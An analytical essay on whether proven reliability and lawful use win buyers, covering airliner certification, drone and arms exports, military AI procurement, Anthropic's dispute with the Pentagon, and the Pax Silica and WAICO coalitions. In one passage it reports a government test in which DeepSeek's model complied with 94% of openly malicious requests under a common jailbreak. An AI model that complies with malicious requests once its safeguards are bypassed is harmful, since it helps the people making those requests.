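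Crashes are so rare that accident records seldom help an airline choose between modern aircraft. Jennings and Xu report in *China's C919 stuck on tarmac in Europe as certification timeline extended* that the C919 had carried more than a million passengers by January 2025. At 150 passengers per flight, that is roughly 7,000 flights. If a good modern airliner has one fatal accident in three million flights, an aircraft a hundred times as dangerous would have one in 30,000. It would still have a 79% chance of completing 7,000 flights without one. A clean record this short is almost no evidence of safety, so regulators examine the engineering instead.

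Airlines can judge another kind of reliability much sooner, which is whether an aircraft is ready to leave on time. Russia's Superjet 100 obtained European certification in 2012, but its few Western customers later gave it up. Wu blames slow deliveries of spare parts, which left aircraft on the ground, and says that China's earlier MA-60 had the same problem. COMAC now sends its own engineers to foreign airlines before the first aircraft arrive. Its trade magazine reported that the two C909s flying for VietJet in Vietnam were ready to depart on schedule 99.92% of the time. That figure comes from the seller, but other airlines can check it with VietJet.

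Proven reliability therefore wins aviation customers, mostly through other airlines' experience rather than the certificate. That proof takes years to build, and a manufacturer can't start until a regulator lets it sell aircraft.

### What AI lacks

No one could issue an AI model the equivalent of a type certificate today, because AI models have no fixed design, agreed tests or authority that other countries follow.

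Regulators sort changes to aircraft designs by importance. Under the agreement between the EU and China, a change is always significant if the aircraft no longer has the same general configuration or construction principles, or if the assumptions behind its certificate no longer hold. Retraining an AI model can change its behaviour in ways that nobody predicted, so a regulator would have to treat almost every new version as significant. Validation takes years, but newer AI models overtake a leading one within months, so developers would be tempted to describe each new model as a small modification of the last. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show the danger of this, since the regulator had treated the plane as a new version of a 1960s design.

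Aviation also has agreed limits on risk. Regulators expect any failure that would cause a catastrophe to be extremely improbable, which usually means less than once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer could run test flights for that long, so engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts. If each of two independent computers fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This calculation works only if the failures are unrelated. MCAS had no backup of this kind because it relied on one sensor. An AI model doesn't have parts with known failure rates, and two copies of it will tend to make the same mistakes. A hospital could use two different models, but they may have been trained on similar data, and nobody can yet say how often both would be wrong together. There is also no agreed limit on how often an AI system may make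 a dangerous mistake in a hospital.

The lack of a recognized authority for certifying AI may matter most for exports. Foong wants European approval for the C919 because other countries rely on it, but an AI developer can't get a certificate that would be as widely trusted in Malaysia, Brazil and Germany. EASA and the FAA earned their position over decades. When the FAA lost credibility over the MAX, other regulators had the skill and access to examine the plane themselves, and airlines could trust the result. If a single national body certified AI models for the world and made a similar mistake, buyers would have no other regulator to rely on.

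## Whether tested and lawful weapons sell better: arms exports

Weapons have no equivalent of the European type certificate that Malaysia's airline group wants for the C919. The buyers are governments, which can run trials, talk to other users and study how a weapon has performed in war. The arms trade is therefore a good test of whether proven reliability wins customers when no outside authority requires it. Unlike airlines, weapons buyers also face the question of whether a product that works perfectly is legal to use. Exporting governments that care about this often restrict what their customers may do, which could lose them sales even if reliability attracts buyers.

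### Who sells the most weapons

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) tracks international deliveries of major weapons such as aircraft, ships and missiles. George, Djokic and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025*, give these figures for the United States, China, Turkey and two other suppliers:

| Supplier | Share of world exports, 2016–20 | Share of world exports, 2021–25 | Change in volume |
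|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 36% | 42% | +27% |
| Russia | 21% | 6.8% | −64% |
| China | 5.5% | 5.6% | +11% |
| Israel | 3.1% | 4.4% | +56% |
| Turkey | 0.9% | 1.8% | +122% |

SIPRI measures the volume of weapons delivered, not the money paid for them, and it counts gifts. Military aid to Ukraine made up 9.4% of American arms exports in 2021–25.

Many buyers of American weapons also want American protection, so the American lead in arms exports is not clear evidence that customers reward the long and expensive testing those weapons go through. Japan got 95% of its imported weapons from the United States, Taiwan 96%, and the European members of NATO 58%. Twelve European countries had 466 American F-35 fighters on order or preselected at the end of 2025. A government that expects American forces to help defend it has good reasons to buy American equipment, even if a rival's equipment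 works just as well.

The collapse in Russia's arms exports isn't good evidence about quality either. Russia needed its weapons at home after it invaded Ukraine, and China, once a large customer, cut its total arms imports by 72%. Pakistan, a friendly government, received 61% of China's own arms exports.

### Chinese drones in Iraq and Jordan

Armed drones allow a closer comparison because China, Turkey and the United States all make aircraft that can circle for hours, watch the ground and fire small missiles. China's CH-4, built by state-owned CASC, looks so much like the American Reaper that critics accuse CASC of copying it.

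Iraq has flown Chinese CH-4 drones since 2015. They reportedly carried out at least 260 strikes on Islamic State between October 2015 and February 2018 (The War Zone, *Only One Of Iraq’s Chinese CH-4B Drones Is Mission Capable*). The American-led coalition told US inspectors general that by the middle of 2019 maintenance problems had left only one of Iraq's more than ten CH-4s fully mission capable (*Lead IG Report to the U.S. Congress*, 2019).

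This may not reflect poor Chinese quality, because the same page of the report describes a similar failure with American equipment. Iraq also had more than ten ScanEagles, small American surveillance drones, and they had flown only two sorties since March. The coalition blamed signal interference, a lapse in maintenance contracts and the absence of Iraqis who were training in the United States. Iraq probably struggled to keep any drone flying. Some of the other CH-4s may also have been partly usable, since "fully mission capable" is a demanding standard.

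Availability can still matter more than price. Suppose one drone costs $4 million and a tenth of the fleet is ready on a typical day. A rival costs $16 million, but four-fifths of its fleet is ready. The buyer then pays $40 million for each cheaper drone that is ready to fly and $20 million for each expensive one. A demonstration flight would not reveal this difference, because maintenance problems can take years to appear.

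Jordan's experience is more damaging to the CH-4's reputation. In June 2019 its air force advertised six of them for sale, about two years after they reportedly arrived. An officer told FlightGlobal that Jordan wanted a smaller air force whose aircraft were easier to sustain, and the 29 aircraft on offer also included old trainers and helicopters. But Jordan had complained about the CH-4's performance in November 2018, and air forces don't usually sell aircraft they are satisfied with after only two years. FlightGlobal did not report a completed sale. The clearest case of a buyer's own trial deciding a purchase is Algeria, which reportedly decided against buying CH-4s after two of them crashed during testing in 2013 and 2014.

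Bad reports did not stop Egypt, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) from buying the CH-4. The Washington think tank CNAS found that Chinese drone sales peaked in 2014, four years before Jordan's complaint became public. The complaints therefore can't explain why the decline began, though they may have made it worse.

### The TB2 and proof from the battlefield

CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) lists 69 sales of armed drones by China, Turkey and the United States between 2018 and September 2023. Turkey accounted for 65% of them, China for 26% and the United States for 8%. Six countries acquired military drones for the first time in 2022, and all six chose the Bayraktar TB2, made by the Turkish company Baykar.

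CNAS attributes sales of Turkey's TB2 drone to favourable publicity from the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, and to short delivery times. It also counts Turkey among the makers of low-cost drones. The sales figures can't show how much the TB2's public combat record, low price and quick delivery each contributed.

War is in some ways a better test of a weapon than a seller's demonstration, because the enemy is trying to make the weapon fail. But the public mostly sees how a drone performs in war through videos its operators choose to release, which show hits and leave out crashes. This is much like an AI developer publishing only its best benchmark scores.

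The value of a weapon's combat record also depends on which enemy the buyer expects to fight. In *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (2020), the political scientists Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann pointed out that drones of that generation were easy to shoot down once detected. Azerbaijan's successful use of Turkish drones against Armenia's Soviet-era air defences was useful evidence for a government fighting rebels with few anti-aircraft weapons, but weak evidence for one that might have to fight Russia.

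The CH-4 had also been in combat, so a combat record alone can't explain Turkey's success. The TB2's record was far better known, and its buyers did not have to rely on what the manufacturer told them. This supports the claim that visible proof helps a seller, though the proof came from other customers' wars rather than a certificate.

Baykar's reputation now seems to help it sell other aircraft. In May 2026 Indonesia ordered 12 of its Kizilelma uncrewed combat jets, with options for up to 48 more, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Deliveries don't start until 2028, and the Kizilelma has a much thinner record than the TB2. Baykar (2026) puts its exports at $2.2 billion in 2025, up from $1.8 billion in 2024, and says it has signed TB2 contracts with 36 countries. Akerlof expected brand names to work this way, because buyers who can't judge a new product rely on what they know of its maker.

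### Which countries acquire armed drones

Sales counts can't show whether buyers chose a supplier or took what they could get. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone*, examined this by testing which characteristics of countries were associated with pursuing and obtaining armed drones from 1994 to 2019. They considered security threats such as terrorism, the desire for status, and whether the country was a democracy.

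Between 1994 and 2010, a country's type of government made no significant difference to whether it pursued or obtained armed drones. From 2011 to 2019, non-democracies became significantly more likely to do both. Horowitz and colleagues attribute the change to China's entry into the export market, which made drones easier to get, mainly for non-democracies. The timing supports this explanation, because if autocracies had always wanted drones more, the difference should have appeared before 2011 too. But other things changed around 2011, including the spread of civil wars in the Middle East, so the timing doesn't prove that China was the cause.

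Their earlier article, which Al Majalla republished, reports that eighteen countries obtained armed drones between 2011 and 2019, and eleven of them bought from China. Nine of those eleven were non-democracies in the year they first acquired the drones. Non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones. The United States exported armed drones only to France in that period.

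The study is about who could get drones, not how reliable the drones were. It shows that a supplier can win customers just by being willing to sell, but it can't show whether those customers would have preferred a better-tested American drone if Washington had offered one.

### The rules on lawful weapons

Several sets of rules apply to the legality of weapons, and they put duties on different governments.

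Legal review is the buyer's job as well as the maker's. Under Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a member state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans that type of weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether soldiers can direct it at a military target. The last question depends partly on reliability, since a missile that lands in random places can't be directed at a target and is therefore unlawful. No international body certifies weapons as lawful, so a seller's own review doesn't relieve the buyer of its duty. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews new weapons under its own rules.

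The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, requires the exporter's government to refuse a sale if it knows that the buyer would use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. Otherwise, the government must weigh the risk of serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, and refuse if the risk is overriding. China joined the treaty in 2020, while the United States signed but never ratified it, so membership is a poor guide to how strict a supplier is.

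The European Union has binding criteria of its own. One requires governments to refuse an export licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer would use the weapons for internal repression or serious violations of humanitarian law. Each member state judges the risk for itself. Before approving a sale, a government must consult any member state that refused an essentially identical one in the last three years, a rule meant to limit undercutting.

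The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal agreement among 35 countries to slow the spread of systems that could deliver nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Members are expected to refuse nearly all exports of drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km, even to buyers with excellent human rights records. The United States adds conditions on lawful use through its own laws and policies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), American law restricts how buyers use the weapons and forbids passing them on without permission, and American officials monitor what happens after the export.

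### Whether conditions send buyers elsewhere

American policy in 2015 required drone buyers to follow international law and not to use unlawful force or surveillance against their own people. Washington could enforce these terms by cutting off spare parts and ammunition. Many people believe that such conditions drive customers to sellers who impose fewer of them. Horowitz and colleagues cite a retired Chinese general, Xu Guangyu, who thought China did well as an arms seller partly because it does not interfere in its customers' politics. American control also bothers law-abiding buyers. France, for example, at one point needed American permission to deploy its armed Reapers.

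The drone figures support this belief less than they seem to, because they combine sales lost when Washington refused to supply a government with sales lost when a buyer rejected Washington's conditions. For most of the 2010s Washington's refusals were the larger problem, and The War Zone describes American export rules as a significant reason for the CH-4's success.

In July 2020 the first Trump administration relaxed those rules by deciding to treat drones slower than 800 km/h as less sensitive, which freed the Predator and Reaper from the presumption of refusal. The Biden administration kept the policy, but CNAS found that the United States still rarely exported armed drones. Large arms deals take years, and the CNAS data stop in 2023, so the change had little time to affect exports. But the MTCR can't have been the whole problem, because Turkey is also a member and dominated the market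 with a drone that carries only about 150 kg, far below the limit.

Washington relaxed the policy again in September 2025 and now reviews large drones much as it reviews fighter aircraft. An American official told Reuters that this would stop the United States "ceding that space to Turkey and China" (Kuramitsu, 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*). The change could allow the sale of more than 100 Reapers that Saudi Arabia requested that spring. Saudi Arabia had already bought Chinese CH-4s, so its request is some evidence that buyers who can turn to a less demanding supplier will still accept American conditions to get a better drone. But the Reapers might be part of a $142 billion arms deal between the two governments, so the Saudis may also have wanted American goodwill.

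The UAE, by contrast, suspended talks on buying F-35 fighters and Reapers in December 2021, and an Emirati official gave restrictions on how it could operate them as one reason. Washington was largely trying to keep American technology away from China, including by pressing the UAE over its use of Huawei equipment. The case therefore shows that conditions can lose sales, but not that buyers were trying to avoid the laws of war.

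Loose conditions do not seem to be enough to win a large share of world arms exports. The United States raised its share to 42% while imposing more conditions than China does, and China's share barely moved. Buyers seem to accept restrictions in return for things China can't offer, including military protection.

A supplier's conduct can also put buyers off, but not always enough to reduce sales. George and colleagues report that Israel's arms exports rose by 56% despite growing reluctance to buy from it because of the civilian death toll in Gaza. Demand for its air defence systems was high, and Germany got 55% of its imported weapons from Israel. Some of the rise may reflect earlier orders, since SIPRI counts deliveries, which often come years after governments place orders.

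*Dangerous Trade* (2015), by the political scientist Jennifer Erickson, suggests why exporting governments might accept conditions on arms sales even if these bring in few customers. She combined export statistics with interviews in Belgium, France, Germany, Britain and the United States, all democracies with large arms industries. Erickson argues that these countries, which had long resisted shared controls on arms exports, came to support them because they wanted other governments to see them as responsible. Signing up did not reliably change what they sold, and she finds that governments followed the rules better when a scandal could embarrass them at home.

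Erickson's account is compatible with the drone research, because she explains why governments adopt the rules and Horowitz and colleagues explain where some of the buyers go. The reputation Erickson describes belongs to governments and matters mostly to other governments and to voters, while the manufacturer loses the order. Her book is therefore not evidence that lawful sellers get more customers. A government might reasonably decide that its standing is worth some lost sales, but it should not expect sales to rise.

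### What buyers of military AI should demand

Military AI makes legal review harder, because whether a system is lawful can depend on where the buyer uses it. Suppose a drone recognises 95% of military vehicles and mistakes 2% of civilian ones for military. At the front, where half of 1,000 vehicles are military, it will correctly flag 475 and wrongly flag 10. On a road behind the front, where only 10 of 1,000 are military, it will flag about 10 correctly and 20 wrongly, so two-thirds of the vehicles it flags will be civilian. A lawyer could reasonably approve the same drone for the front and reject it for the road.

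The seller can respond by publishing the error rates and the conditions in which it measured them, which helps the buyer's lawyers decide which uses are lawful. It can also write a contract that forbids using the drone on such roads, whatever the buyer's lawyers conclude. People often call both responsible selling, but a defence ministry is likely to welcome the test results much more than the ban.

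In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a SIPRI paper published in February, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) say a buyer should ask whether it needs AI for the job, keep an independent ability to test suppliers' claims and make clear who is responsible for each decision. They want governments to publish what they expect, including acceptable error rates, documentation and testing methods, and to write these into the requirements before inviting bids. They also want the contract to state what the supplier must prove and who is responsible for failures. Many governments have already endorsed principles for responsible military AI, but Goussac and Boulanin find it hard to establish how those principles affect purchases.

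They also explain why buyers find this difficult. Traditional procurement assumes a finished product that behaves predictably, but suppliers keep updating AI systems and often can't explain a particular output. Terms such as "new weapon" in Article 36 are undefined, so it is unclear which updates need another legal review. Armed forces are also in a hurry. In a shorter essay for SIPRI, Goussac warned that letting individual units buy their own AI could reduce bureaucracy but leave nobody with the expertise to recognise a supplier's exaggerated claims.

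The Ukrainian state has launched an online marketplace where military units can choose from more than 1,000 products. Products reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review first, but few details of the review are public. The government has said it does not plan to regulate AI in defence, because it wants rapid innovation.

The United States requires rigorous testing and senior officials' approval for autonomous weapons, but it is unclear how these rules fit with programmes such as Replicator, which aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Britain requires responsible practices in all its defence AI projects. In November 2025 it launched a pilot, the AI Model Arena, which compares models using the defence ministry's own benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security.

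As Goussac and Boulanin describe these three cases, no supplier won a contract because it had better proof than its rivals. The Ukrainian and American reviews are pass-or-fail, like a type certificate. Britain's arena could do more to distinguish between suppliers, since it scores models on tests that the sellers did not choose. If British officials start awarding contracts based on those scores, that would be good evidence that defence buyers reward proven reliability.

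### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 the US defence department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In February President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security, and the department designated it a supply chain risk. Governments more often use such labels for foreign suppliers they distrust, as Britain did with Huawei.

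Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026).

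In Washington, an appeals court refused in April to suspend the parallel designation, then upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work that the department considered authorised. The decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

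Winning in California would not have brought the Pentagon back as a customer, because Lin's ruling did not require it to buy from Anthropic. A senior official said in June that the department had completed about two-thirds of its move to other systems, according to MeriTalk. Court documents showed that rivals, including OpenAI, were preparing to replace Anthropic in parts of the government.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is stronger evidence than the drone market that limits on a buyer's conduct can lose a customer. Drone buyers chose between different aircraft at different prices, but the Pentagon was already using Claude and turned against Anthropic over the company's terms. It evidently found Claude useful. TechSpot reports that the military used it in the January raid in Venezuela and in the war with Iran, and Lin said that the government's continued use undercut its claim that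 Anthropic was a risk.

However, the dispute was also political, since Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising the government's views. Few other customers could retaliate in this way, and other federal agencies went on using Anthropic's models.

The case does not test whether lawful AI sells, because both sides accepted that the Pentagon would have to obey the law. They disagreed about whether Anthropic could rule out uses that the Pentagon considered lawful. Better test results would not have settled the dispute. An audit could show how often Claude misidentifies a target, but Katsas was concerned that Anthropic might deliberately change the model later. Huawei's critics also worried about a supplier's future conduct, although they feared the supplier's government.

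Foreign defence ministries might react differently to Anthropic's limits. A ban on mass surveillance of Americans would not help a German or Japanese ministry that wants the same protection for its own citizens. The ministry would also share the Pentagon's worry that the supplier could alter the model after purchase, and would have to consider what Washington might order the supplier to do. Running an open-weight model on its own machines would remove much of that worry, even if nobody had audited the model.

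## Whether proof of safety attracts partner governments

Governments often want other countries as partners as well as customers. The United States wants partners that will sell it minerals, keep advanced chips away from China and build their AI on American technology. China wants partners that will use its models and support its ideas for governing AI globally. Each has set up an international grouping to recruit partners, and each promises AI that is safe or trustworthy. If proof of safety attracts governments, it should appear in the terms of membership or in the reasons governments give for joining.

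### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to protect AI's supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the founding declaration with the United States, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF. India signed in February 2026, and Bhandari (2026) thought this surprisingly quick in *India Signs the Pax Silica*. The European Union and Kazakhstan joined at a summit in Washington on 25 June, and by August there were 25 signatories.

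Members of Pax Silica get access to shared investments in AI projects. At the June summit, the State Department also announced a training school with Stanford University and plans for an economic security zone in Kazakhstan to protect mineral supplies, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* defends the grouping but acknowledges that critics call it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States.

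NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces the declaration, whose signatories promise trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. They also aim to build only trusted information networks, which they describe as free from the control of countries or entities of concern. Trust here depends on who controls the network. The text requires no test, audit or certificate from suppliers, so a careless company from a friendly country could qualify where a careful Chinese one could not.

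The Lithuanian government's *Pax Silica Declaration* is a milder version of the same text. It keeps the reference to trusted networks but omits the one to countries of concern, and it refers to "excessive" dependencies instead of "coercive" ones. The milder wording was probably easier to accept for governments that didn't want to single out China, but it leaves trust undefined.

Thirty-five countries signed a separate statement on AI in June. In the text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, they support "pro-innovation" regulation and say they will look for ways to export their AI technology together. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises this as choosing pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Nguyen expects democracies to adopt common standards that shut out unproven systems,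 but so far the largest American-led coalition on AI has agreed on lighter rules. Its members can still demand test results when they buy AI themselves.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among the founders. Seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Georgia, signed on 31 July (Fudan University, 2026), bringing the total to 36, more than Pax Silica has.

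*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists the organisation's aims as wider access to AI, more international cooperation, and safe, ethical and trustworthy systems. The organisation will mainly align technical standards, make systems work together and support open-source AI. None of these aims or activities requires a member or supplier to show that a system is safe.

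Aligning standards could eventually lead to proof of safety if members agreed on a set of tests and accepted each other's results, much as European and Chinese aviation regulators have begun to do. China also plans a pilot programme for AI ethics review, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026). A review based in China would face the same doubts that Nguyen raised about an evaluator in Shenzhen, though governments that have just joined a Shanghai-based body may not share them.

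For now China's offer is mostly practical. Al Manassa, an Egyptian news site, describes it as open-source models, training and infrastructure support for developing countries. The same practical appeal has won Chinese models many developers in Africa.

### Washington's draft letter

On 14 August 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter warning the 35 signatories of the June statement not to join both sides. In a passage that The Jerusalem Post carried, officials wrote, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." They added that a country could not combine Pax Silica with initiatives whose expectations conflicted with it. The draft was undated and did not name China. Reuters could not find out when Washington would send the letter, or whether it would do so in this form.

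Officials were worried about Kazakhstan, which had joined Pax Silica and WAICO three weeks apart and was the only country then known to belong to both. *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026), from Azattyq Asia, the Central Asian service of the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, relays a report that a senior US diplomat, Paul Kapur, visited Astana in late August and objected to the double membership. Around the same time, President Tokayev told China's Xinhua agency that states should have fair access to modern technology and that Kazakhstan's approach to this agreed with China's. Wilder Alejandro Sánchez, a Washington consultant who follows Central Asia, thought the American pressure could easily backfire.

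The letter's condition for partnership is exclusivity. To stay in Pax Silica, Kazakhstan would have to leave WAICO, whether or not it tested the AI systems it bought. Kazakhstan's decision to join both groups is also hard to explain by safety, because a government that had compared the two sides' AI and found one more dependable would have had little reason to join both. A desire for American investment and Chinese models would explain the decision better.

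Other governments may be able to avoid choosing between the U.S. and China. Dhanani (2026), in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*, points out that India and the Gulf states are also expanding what they offer.

### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025 to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, data systems, AI models, and applications for uses such as health care or farming. Each proposal lists its target countries. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees, insurance and diplomatic help.

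A package must also include measures to secure its models and systems, including against cyber attack, and must comply with American export controls. This is the closest that either side's offer comes to a safety requirement. But securing a model against intruders doesn't show that it gives a hospital correct answers, and the order doesn't require a body independent of the seller to check the model's security or its accuracy.

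The program has so far produced little evidence of what foreign governments want. In October 2025 the Commerce Department was still asking companies how the program should work. In June 2026 Winter-Levy and Tawil argued in *It’s Not Too late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that Washington should use it as a tool of foreign policy, not to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. If eight of ten supported deals would have happened without support, the program has won two customers, and counting all ten would overstate its effect. Similarly, a foreign ministry may have accepted the security measures because they came with chips it wanted.

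Buying a complete package also makes it harder for the buyer to switch suppliers. DoorDash could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but a government that buys its chips, cloud, models and applications from one American group could not replace them that quickly. The more a package contains, the more the buyer has to trust the US government as well as the product.

### How each side talks about safety

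American officials and writers talk mostly about trust. In April 2026 the State Department told its diplomats worldwide to raise concerns with foreign governments about Chinese companies copying American models, according to a cable described in Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026). The complaint was mainly about stolen intellectual property, and that gives a foreign hospital little reason to avoid a model that works.

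The US government has published better evidence than this. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. CAISI works for a government that wants DeepSeek to lose customers, but other governments could repeat the test because anyone can download DeepSeek's models. Less than a year later, 36 countries signed up to China's organisation. This is only weak evidence that they didn't care about the result, because signing up isn't the same as buying DeepSeek.

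China presents its AI through the United Nations as open, accessible and safe. Its 2025 plan for governing AI, reproduced in Digital Watch's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls AI an international public good. The WAICO agreement refers to the UN Charter, and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The Chinese word for "safe", *anquan*, also means "secure", so a promise of safe AI can mean protecting the state as much as preventing mistakes.

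Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, takes the opposite view of the UN. He promotes "innovation sovereignty" and believes that the digital sovereignty discussed in UN forums risks "synchronized mediocrity", according to Startmag's *All about Pax Silica*. A government that wants a say in global rules might therefore prefer China's grouping, whatever it thinks of Chinese models.

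### Agreements on military AI

Military partners have more reason than most to want proof, because allied forces may have to rely on each other's systems in battle. In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which is not legally binding. Signatories agree that they should review whether their systems are lawful, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test systems rigorously throughout their service lives, and be able to switch off any system that behaves in unintended ways. By late 2024 nearly 60 countries had endorsed it, most of them American allies and partners, but China and Russia had not.

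Governments have held three summits on responsible military AI. At The Hague in 2023, the United States and China supported a general call to action. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a more detailed blueprint, but China did not. At A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a declaration on human responsibility, clear chains of command, risk assessment and testing. Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China refused. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but fear that rivals won't accept them.

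Unlike Pax Silica, these agreements are about testing, but signatories promise only to test their own weapons. They don't have to show anyone the results, and no outside body checks the testing. Allies can tell from the list of signatories which governments say they care about testing, but not which have dependable systems.

The American refusal at A Coruña is still a useful test of whether such promises keep partners. If they did, refusing should have damaged some of Washington's partnerships. Yet Britain and South Korea remained in Pax Silica, and Startmag also lists Germany and the Netherlands as signatories. It is a mild test, because the United States still requires its own forces to test autonomous weapons and has defence treaties with many of these countries. Allies that depend on American protection would probably have tolerated much more.

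### Access as a condition of trust

A partner also needs to know that the AI will be available when needed. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this extension of export controls to AI model access unprecedented. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for all users. It restored Mythos 5 to selected partners on 26 June, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

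If a ministry's contract allows a service to be down 0.1% of the time, or just under nine hours a year, an 18-day outage would use up about 49 years of that allowance.

Five Democratic senators wrote in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that allies might come to doubt that American systems would be "reliably available when needed", and that companies and governments might turn to Chinese models as a hedge. As members of the opposition, the senators had a political reason to criticise the order, but they accepted that the security concern might have been real. They mainly objected that nobody outside the government knew the standard the models had failed. Daniel Remler of CNAS, a former State Department adviser, said the industry was "kind of frozen in place" after the decision, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026).

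The case is awkward for people who want more testing, because foreign customers lost access over a safety check. Officials later described the concern behind the order as a narrow jailbreak finding. Close government scrutiny may make a developer a less dependable supplier, unless the scrutiny follows known rules. Aviation has such rules, under which the EU and China must promptly justify any emergency action against each other's aircraft.

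Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Panama and Kazakhstan all joined Pax Silica in the week of its summit, which took place on the thirteenth day of the suspension, when foreign governments could use neither model. Their governments had probably decided well before 12 June, and they were joining for minerals and investment more than for Fable. The timing is therefore weak evidence on whether dependable access decides who joins a coalition. It shows only that a short suspension didn't make new members withdraw at the last moment.

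Membership of Pax Silica has not protected access since then either. Singapore was among the first to sign. In November 2026 new American rules gave cloud companies 90 days to obtain licences showing that they were not serving restricted Chinese users. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply, according to a Financial Times story summarised in seldon.report's *26 November 2026* (2026).

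The supply of Chinese models is not guaranteed either. On 16 October Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including models and agents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover models that customers run on servers abroad, but not models they use over the internet. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax have since completed the registration they need to release models openly overseas. A government can keep a Chinese model it has already downloaded, but it may need Beijing's consent to get the next version.

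### The reasons governments give

No public evidence shows that any government joined or stayed out of either grouping because of test results. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) gives secure chip supplies, better coordination among allies and opportunities for European business as reasons for signing. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* (2026) presents membership as a way to develop AI infrastructure and high-tech manufacturing. Tokayev praised WAICO for helping countries coordinate their work on AI.

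Some ministries may have worried about the safeguards on Chinese models without saying so in official statements. But they had little reason to hide such worries, since concern for safety sounds better than wanting investment, so their silence is some evidence that they weren't worried. It doesn't show that governments would ignore proof of safety if they had it, because neither grouping has made independent test results part of its offer.

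The closest case to proof winning a partner is in the United Arab Emirates, which wants American chips. Around the time of the June summit, the Abu Dhabi company G42 proposed a system that would let others continuously verify where its American chips were and who was using them, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*. G42 pitched it as a model for other Pax Silica members. If Washington accepts such a system, verifiable evidence will have helped maintain a partnership, but it will be the customer proving its good conduct to the supplier's government.

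## Whether AI buyers can judge reliability and will pay for it

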